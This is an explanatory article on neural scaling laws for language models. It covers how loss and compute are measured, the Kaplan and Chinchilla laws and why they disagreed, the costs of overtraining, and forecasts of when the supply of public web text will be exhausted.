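# Scaling laws for foundation models and the exhaustion of public training data

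## How are these models trained, and how is their progress measured?

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate how well an AI model predicts to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. They concern foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on a broad mass of data and then adapt to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have found that these models improve at a steady and fairly predictable rate as they grow, provided that the training data grow too. Language models train mostly on text that people have written and put online. The supply of this text is limited, and forecasters have tried to estimate when developers will have used it all.

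Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) to emphasize the models' "critically central yet incomplete character". They are central because many products rest on a few of them and inherit their defects, and incomplete because somebody still has to adapt them to each use. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) adds that the broad first stage of training typically uses unlabelled data, which nobody has marked up with right answers, and that adapting the finished model to a specific task then takes only a limited amount of labelled data.

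### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, though the ratio depends on the tokenizer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a training dataset of 16.2 billion words of web pages, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. At 0.8 words per token, a 100,000-word novel is 125,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens is eight million such novels.

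A model is a long calculation that combines a sequence of tokens with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, N. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two years later a model with 70 billion was not unusual.

Training sets the model's parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model is given an enormous amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, explains that a chunk of five tokens gives four predictions: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, with a mask that hides later tokens from each prediction. Backpropagation then works out which small change to each parameter would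 have made the correct tokens more probable. The optimizer makes those changes, and the cycle repeats on the next batch of text.

Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the text supplies both the input and the correct answer, and nobody has to label anything. Developers can therefore train on any page of prose, which is why they could build these models from the web and why the amount of text in the world matters to them.

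### Loss and perplexity

To score a model, researchers run it over a piece of text and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign, and average the results. This average is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty rises steeply as the probability falls towards zero.

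Suppose a model meets the sentence "He buttered the toast." and, having seen "He", gives these (invented) probabilities to the four tokens that follow.

| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| buttered | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| toast | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.70 |

The one poor guess, "buttered", accounts for two thirds of the total. If the model had given "buttered" a probability of 0.1, the loss would have been 1.12.

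Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.70 gives a perplexity of e^1.70, or about 5.5. A model that gave a probability of 0.25 to every true token would have a perplexity of exactly 4, so one can loosely read perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among. Sebastian Raschka warns against taking this literally, since some tokens in a real text are nearly certain and others are hard to predict. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

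Loss has a minimum of zero and no maximum. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8, and a model that was confidently wrong could score worse. No model will reach zero on ordinary prose, because what came before never fully determines what a person writes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the whole process as training a compressor, which is mathematically the same thing as a predictor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help.

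Researchers score a model on held-out text, meaning text it did not train on. Training loss can keep falling just because the model is memorising its examples, and a low score would then not measure how well it handles new text. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing.

Keeping test data out of the training data gets harder as the training set grows. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Chinchilla reached a perplexity of 7.16 and Gopher 7.75, which are losses of 1.97 and 2.05. But Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text, so more of the test articles might have been in its training data, and the researchers said they gave more weight to tests where this was less of a concern.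 One was MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects. Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, so a small difference in loss, 0.08, went with a clear difference in what the models could do.

Losses can be compared directly only when they are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model under the first ChatGPT, scored a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. That is a perplexity of 2.7, far below Chinchilla's 7.16, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is the better model, because the two figures come from different kinds of text and different tokenizers. The tokenizer matters because it determines how many predictions the model makes for a given text. Suppose one tokenizer splits a word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5,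 for an average loss of 0.69 per token. Another tokenizer keeps the word whole and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. The model has predicted the word equally well in both cases. To remove this effect of the tokenizer, researchers divide the total penalty by the number of bytes in the raw text instead of the number of tokens, a measure called bits per byte.

### What the loss leaves out

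Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on example answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things. The pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

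The loss is therefore a real but partial measure of a model's ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that it misses "at least half the picture". He also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value of the loss. Kaplan still considers it an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. It is the natural measure for a study of training data, since pretraining is the stage that uses trillions of tokens of text.

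### Compute

The cost of pretraining follows from the size of the model and the length of the text. Researchers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule that nearly everyone now uses. To run one token through the model, the computer uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N for every token, and for a training run of D tokens

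C ≈ 6ND.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the parameters that only look up tokens in the vocabulary, and a part of the calculation that grows with the length of the passage but is small in large models. It also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so they do less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size.

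Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need almost nineteen years for that, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Gopher has four times as many parameters, 280 billion, but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and Hoffmann and colleagues calculate 5.76 × 10^23 by a fuller method. The two models therefore took about the same amount of compute to train. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens, and vice versa.

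Training budgets have grown a great deal since Chinchilla. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's budget.

### Power laws

Quantities that vary this much are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Chinchilla's training compute was a little over two orders of magnitude below 10^26 FLOP. The models that Kaplan and colleagues trained span more than six orders of magnitude in parameter count.

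Over ranges like these the loss falls roughly as a power law, which means that multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting point. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a loss close to proportional to C^(-0.05), where C is the training compute. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP therefore cuts the loss by 11%, and so does going from 10^25 to 10^26, though the second step takes a hundred thousand times as much compute as the first. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

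A loss curve of the form L = A × C^(-α) is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each equal step is a tenfold increase, because taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log C. The exponent α is the steepness of the line. On ordinary axes the same curve drops sharply and then seems to go flat, which can make it look as though progress has stopped. If the loss has a floor that no amount of scaling can remove, the logarithmic plot is straight only after the floor is subtracted.

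Researchers fit the law to many small runs, then extend the straight line to forecast the loss of a large run before they pay for it, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. The line may not stay straight outside the range of the experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, classes these laws as local empirical models, whose slopes can differ from one experimental regime to another.

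### Tokens read once and tokens read again

The D in C ≈ 6ND is the number of tokens that the model processes, including repeats. One full pass over the training dataset is an epoch. If U is the number of unique tokens, a run of five epochs over U = 500 million tokens processes D = 2.5 billion. For a model of 700 million parameters, one of the configurations that Lovelace and colleagues trained, this takes about 10^19 FLOP. A single pass over 2.5 billion tokens of fresh text would take the same amount of compute.

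A model generally learns less from reading text a second time than from reading new text. This problem did not arise in the early experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues kept all the runs in their analysis under one epoch, so every token was new to the model, and the scaling law they fitted depends on that assumption.

A developer with money can raise C by buying more chips, but cannot increase the supply of human writing nearly as fast. Lovelace and colleagues report that training compute is already growing faster than the supply of high-quality data, and that data is even more limited in mathematics, code and languages with little written material. If better models need more text, the finite supply may limit further improvement.

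## How does performance depend on parameters and data?

Before language models became large, researchers were already measuring how error falls as training data grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) cut training datasets for several tasks into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset they searched for the model that did best on held-out data. These searches took about 50 years of GPU time. On every task, error fell as a power law in the amount of data, but how steeply it fell varied widely.

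| Task | What counts as error | Exponent | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 4% lower |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 6% lower |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8% lower |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% lower |
| Image classification | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 19% lower |

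The rows use different measures of error, so they are only roughly comparable. Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, at which doubling the data would cut the error by 29% or 50%. The exponent for language was far lower. At 0.066, halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much text.

Two quite different word-prediction networks had almost the same scaling exponent. The better design had lower error at every data size, but its error fell at about the same rate as data grew. Model size limited how much data a model could use. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours.

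### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this work to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, published a few months earlier, had already proposed a way to predict error from model size and data together. Kaplan's team studied language over a much wider range and added compute as a third variable. They trained their models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

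To isolate the effect of size, they trained models of many sizes to near convergence on the whole dataset. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one design on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the held-out loss no longer fell. The two fits were

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 when parameters are the scarce input, and

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 when data are.

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 6%. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. Models trained on this text also improved at nearly the same rate when tested on books and Wikipedia.

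They then asked how a developer should use a fixed compute budget. The model size that gave the lowest loss grew as N ∝ C^0.73. Because C ≈ 6ND, the number of training tokens must grow as D ∝ C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The best runs ended well before the loss stopped falling. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

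Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as Gopher. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

The 2020 paper pointed out that if the text grows so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. The two lines cross at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though Kaplan and colleagues thought each figure could be off by a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws must break down at or before that point.

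### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis with larger models and a different training schedule. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens.

In one method they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Small models read a lot of text and large ones little, and plotting loss against size gave a valley whose lowest point is the best size for that budget. The third method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

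L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The three methods gave N ∝ C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46. All three imply that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, which contradicts the 2020 advice.

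The constants in the formula turned out to be wrong, though DeepMind's conclusion held. DeepMind had not released its measurements, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 245 of the runs from a figure in DeepMind's paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio its other two methods supported.

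There were two causes. The paper reported β as 0.28, rounded from 0.2849, which shifts the data penalty by 13% when D is around 10^11 tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper's range for the exponent 0.46 was implausibly narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

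Their own fit, with five outlying runs left out, is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted data from the same figure with a more exact method. It estimated the exponent for model size at about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the one DeepMind reported.

### The best split of a compute budget

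The compute-optimal split follows from the formula and C = 6ND. With the budget fixed, a model that is 1% larger can train on only about 1% less text. The size penalty then falls by α percent of itself, and the data penalty rises by β percent of itself. The loss is lowest where these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

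With the corrected constants, G is about 0.12 and the exponents are 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the best model has 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion training tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. This is close to what DeepMind trained. The ratio falls by only 6% for each tenfold increase in compute, so practitioners treat it as constant and round it to 20.

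A constant ratio gives a simple rule for data. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, and so

D = √(20C/6).

The amount of text a developer needs grows with the square root of the compute. A budget of 10^26 FLOP, the upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026, requires about 18 trillion tokens and a dense model of 0.9 trillion parameters.

The correction considerably increases the projected need for data. For 100 times more compute, the 2020 exponents imply 29 times more parameters and about 3.5 times more text, while the Chinchilla law implies 10 times more of each. A developer starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 4.9 trillion under the old rule and 14 trillion under the new one, and the gap widens as compute grows further.

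Under the formula, more parameters can't make up for missing text, because the data penalty stays at B/D^β however large the model is. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would reach a loss of 1.892. A finite model trained on 14 trillion tokens with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would reach 1.886.

The same constants show what was wrong with Gopher, which used about as much compute as Chinchilla.

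| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size penalty | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

By the formula, Gopher's larger size lowered its loss by 0.03 relative to Chinchilla's, and its smaller amount of training text raised it by 0.06. DeepMind measured a gap of 0.08 on Wikipedia articles, wider than the formula predicts. The formula was for different text, and Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, a slightly changed tokenizer and a different mix of sources, so comparing the two models is not a clean test of how to split compute between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind ran a cleaner test on a smaller scale. They used 10^21 FLOP to train each of two models with the same proportions, one of the size their rule implied (2.8 billion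 parameters) and one of the size the 2020 rule implied (4.7 billion). The smaller model, which was trained on more text, finished with the lower loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's different result to its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run and lower it towards the end. The 2020 study used the same long schedule for every run, so models evaluated after a small part of the planned text had not yet had their learning rate lowered. Their loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that fit the shorter run, which made training on less text seem less effective than it is.

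Later experiments didn't support this explanation. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the OpenAI team's parameter counts, which left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The size of this table depends mainly on the vocabulary, so it is a small part of a large model but half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Small models therefore looked smaller than they were, and the best size seemed to rise more steeply with compute.

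Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs at the model sizes in the 2020 study, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that study reported. They also trained five very small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 set-up and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The exponent they reproduced is higher than 0.73 because the OpenAI team measured 0.88 directly and reached 0.73 only after adjusting for batch size, the amount of text in each training step.

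| Set-up | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune learning rate and batch size for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Like the embeddings, it makes up a larger share of small models than of large ones, and ignoring it understated small models' compute by up to 90%. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, longer than the best run for a small budget. Small models therefore had to train on more text than was optimal to finish the warm-up.

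Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, although DeepMind had favored the mismatch as the explanation. The last row agrees with the Chinchilla result without any decay. All these problems shrink as models grow, which may be why they distorted the results of a study of small models. Porian and colleagues' largest model had 901 million parameters, so they could only show that small experiments are consistent with the Chinchilla law when run with care. The evidence at large scale still comes mostly from DeepMind.

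### How far the rule holds

DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Chinchilla used about 200 times that much compute, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use more than 30,000 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues saw warning signs in their data. The best model size departed from a straight line at the highest budgets, and fits to the smallest runs gave different forecasts from fits to the largest. They thought they might still be overestimating the best size for large models, in which case the best runs would need even more text.

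Extrapolation can still work. The open-source Marin project titled its 2026 report on the Delphi models "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit", according to *About Delphi*, FriendliAI's model card for one of them. But the forecast depends on the formula used. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fitted two formulas to the same runs, and they agreed on the best model size only over a short range of compute.

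The Chinchilla formula adds a size penalty to a data penalty, which assumes that extra text lowers the loss of a small model as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested this assumption in *Skaling* (2026) on 404 published runs and 134 of their own. Increasing size and text together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The formula's errors were largest for large models trained on little text and small models trained on a lot. The Meta team raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k, much as the 2020 formula had done, and cut the typical error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On DeepMind's original measurements, the fitted k was closer to 1, the value at which the new formula is identical to Chinchilla's, and the two did about equally well.

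The new formula also changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters. This ratio fell as compute rose on the published runs, but the fit to Meta's own runs implied that it should rise. The two sets of runs differed in training data and network design, and Videau and colleagues conclude only that the direction depends on such differences. Extrapolated ten times beyond the published runs, the old and new formulas disagreed about the ratio by roughly a factor of ten. This matters less for the demand for text, because D depends on the square root of the ratio, so a tenfold error in the ratio becomes roughly a threefold error in tokens.

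The floor E is also not well established. On the published runs, the Chinchilla formula gives 0.45 and Meta's gives 0.03. None of these runs came close enough to the floor to locate it, so the fitted values are not reliable estimates of the true unpredictability of language.

A developer who runs every small test at 20 tokens per parameter can't tell the two penalties apart, because they always shrink together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that this makes the fitted constants more uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic errors in the valley method to the parabolas that DeepMind drew through its valleys. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are one third, so the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(-1/6) and only the coefficients A and B remain to be measured. If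 so, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the cube of B/A, and a 10% error in B/A becomes a 33% error in the ratio.

The exponents seem to depend less on the text than the best ratio of tokens to parameters does. DeepMind got exponents of 0.50 on a second collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the Chinese lab DeepSeek found that fewer tokens per parameter worked best with higher-quality text, while Porian and colleagues cite another team that found a higher ratio for its models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also fits a separate law for each of three network designs and gets a different best split for each. The Chinchilla law assumes fresh text, so a developer who repeats text needs a modified law.

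Nobody has fully explained why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues listed this among their caveats in 2020, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called it an open question.

### From loss to task scores

On average, models with lower loss score better on tasks. Chinchilla outscored Gopher on the MMLU exam questions and also on BIG-bench, a varied collection of 62 tasks, where it got 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Chinchilla's MMLU result, in March 2022, was above the 63.4% that a group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted for June 2023.

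Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but lower on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher, but its own text was no less toxic. When Hoffmann and colleagues had both models write 25,000 passages without a prompt, the average toxicity scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

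Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, started from the Chinchilla formula and predicted both the loss and the average task performance of models trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. The average hides failures on single tasks and depends on which tasks are included.

Small experiments are also limited because many abilities don't show up in small models. Porian and colleagues call forecasting these abilities from small runs an important open problem. They add that researchers can fine-tune small models on a task and score those instead, but that the clean power laws may then disappear. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point by comparison with economics, where smooth growth in total output doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

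### Images, speech and other data

The Baidu experiments had already found power laws for images and speech. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) reviews several later studies of images that also found power laws, including one that scaled both data and compute for vision transformers. In 2020 a team that included several of the OpenAI researchers extended the power law for language to images, video, mathematics and combinations of text and images.

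A power law alone does not determine how much data a larger compute budget needs. The 2020 extension found N ∝ C^0.73, like the original, but Porian and colleagues note that it made the same errors in counting compute and setting the warm-up length. They consider it an open question whether the Chinchilla split holds for vision. They also cite a study of simpler fully connected networks that found an exponent of only 0.35 for model size. With 100 times more compute, those networks would need about 20 times more data, twice the increase under the Chinchilla law.

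### Overtraining

The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. If a model will serve many requests, the total cost can be lower if the developer builds one smaller than the compute-optimal size and trains it on more text, a deliberate practice called overtraining.

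Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Their formula for the best size was inaccurate, but small departures from the true best size still add little compute, because any smooth curve is nearly flat near its minimum. Developers have departed much further from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give 160 billion.

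With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model of this size trained on this much text. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with about 34 billion parameters and 0.65 trillion tokens. The overtrained model needs more than 20 times as much text and between five and six times as much training compute, but is about a quarter of the size. These figures are only illustrative, because Meta used its own data and recipe, and the formula is least accurate for runs this far from compute-optimal.

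Whether to train a smaller model on more data than the compute-optimal recipe calls for depends on how heavily people will use it. The Delphi models follow the recipe, but FriendliAI notes that a smaller, overtrained model may be better for heavy use.

Overtraining increases the amount of text needed at any compute budget. For a ratio of r tokens per parameter, the square-root rule becomes D = √(rC/6), so raising r from 20 to 1,900 multiplies the text needed by almost ten. Training with 10^26 FLOP would then take about 180 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion.

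## How much public text is there, and when would it run out?

Whether developers can keep finding trillions of tokens for each new model depends on how much text the web holds. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text people have put online and how fast training sets were growing, then projected when training sets would be as large as that stock. The same six researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, revised the forecast in a paper with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and gave an 80% chance that developers would begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date.

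Public text would "run out" when a single training run used all of it that was worth using. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the version presented at a machine-learning conference, describes this as the point when models train on datasets "roughly equal in size" to the available stock. A developer planning a larger run would then have no new public text to add, but could still reuse the same text to train later models.

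### Counting the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words, ranging from very common to rare, and measured what share of the pages in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, contain each word. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appeared on one in a thousand RefinedWeb pages and Google reported 250 million results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages.

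Each word gives a noisy answer. Across the 100 words, the median was 250 billion pages and the mean 330 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token of English takes up about four bytes, a conversion that *The Life of a Token* (2026) also uses for training corpora. The size of the indexed web is therefore roughly

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

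The published median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The text of 250 billion pages takes up 1.75 petabytes, which would fit on fewer than a hundred large hard drives.

Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of the web, has archived about 75 billion unique addresses. The same multiplication gives 130 trillion tokens, which matches the published estimate. Anyone can download this text, so the reachable stock is at least that large before filtering.

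The count of Google's pages is less certain. Villalobos and colleagues took their result counts from Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page does for the same words. An earlier study estimated a much smaller index, mostly because it used the search page. The method also assumes that RefinedWeb and Google's index have a similar mix of languages. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but one survey puts the English share of the web at about 20%. If the survey is right, the true total could be up to 2.25 times larger.

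### How fast the stock grows

In 2022 the team modelled the growth of online text as the product of world population, the share of people online and the amount each user writes in a year, which they assumed was constant. They tested the model on monthly posts to the discussion site Reddit, and it fitted better than plain exponential growth or a curve that levels off. The model implied that the stock of online text was growing by about 7% a year and that this rate would fall to 1% by 2100.

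The size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for about a decade, even though the number of internet users has grown by 1.8% a year and Wikipedia by 2.6%. The researchers suggest three explanations. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so deletions may roughly cancel out new pages. Google may also cap its index and drop the least useful pages as better ones appear. Or the measurements may favour Western sites, while most new internet users live elsewhere.

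The 2024 forecast allows for growth of 0 to 10% a year. Epoch AI separately projected in August 2024 that the indexed web would grow 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year. The growth rate has little effect on when the text would run out, because training sets have been more than doubling every year.

### From raw text to effective tokens

Much of the raw web is useless for training, so developers filter out menus, advertisements, spam and duplicate pages. The 2024 forecast assumes that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to use. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 20%, which leaves about 100 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens.

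The forecast then multiplies the stock by 3 to 5, because developers can train on the same text more than once with little loss of benefit, at least for the first few passes. The low ends of both adjustments give 510 × 0.1 × 3 ≈ 150 trillion tokens, and the high ends give 510 × 0.4 × 5 ≈ 1,000 trillion. The published estimate is about 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

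The effective stock counts every token a model can usefully process, including some that it reads a second or third time. Developers usually report the size of their training sets in unique tokens. A training set of 30 trillion unique tokens is a tenth the size of the effective stock, but nearly a third of the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens that remain after filtering.

### When demand meets supply

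The forecast combines two projections of demand. One extends the past trend in the size of training sets. The largest had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The other projection estimates the amount of text from projected compute, using the square-root rule.

The table below reproduces the trend projection. It starts from demand of 10 trillion tokens and supply of 300 trillion at the beginning of 2024, and has supply growing by 5% a year, the middle of the assumed range.

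| Start of year | Demand (trillion tokens) | Effective stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 300 |
| 2025 | 24 | 315 |
| 2026 | 58 | 331 |
| 2027 | 138 | 347 |
| 2028 | 332 | 365 |
| 2029 | 796 | 383 |

Demand passes supply early in 2028, when both are a little under 400 trillion tokens. Two years earlier, a training run would still have used less than a fifth of the stock. Because demand grows exponentially, a developer would get little warning from looking at how much text remained.

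The compute projection gives almost the same result. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, which the square-root rule converts to √(20 × 5 × 10^28 ÷ 6) ≈ 4.1 × 10^14 tokens, or 410 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so compute would have to grow nearly fivefold every year to get there. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. By the same rule, demand for tokens would grow by a factor of 2 to 2.2 a year, close to the 2.4 in the other projection.

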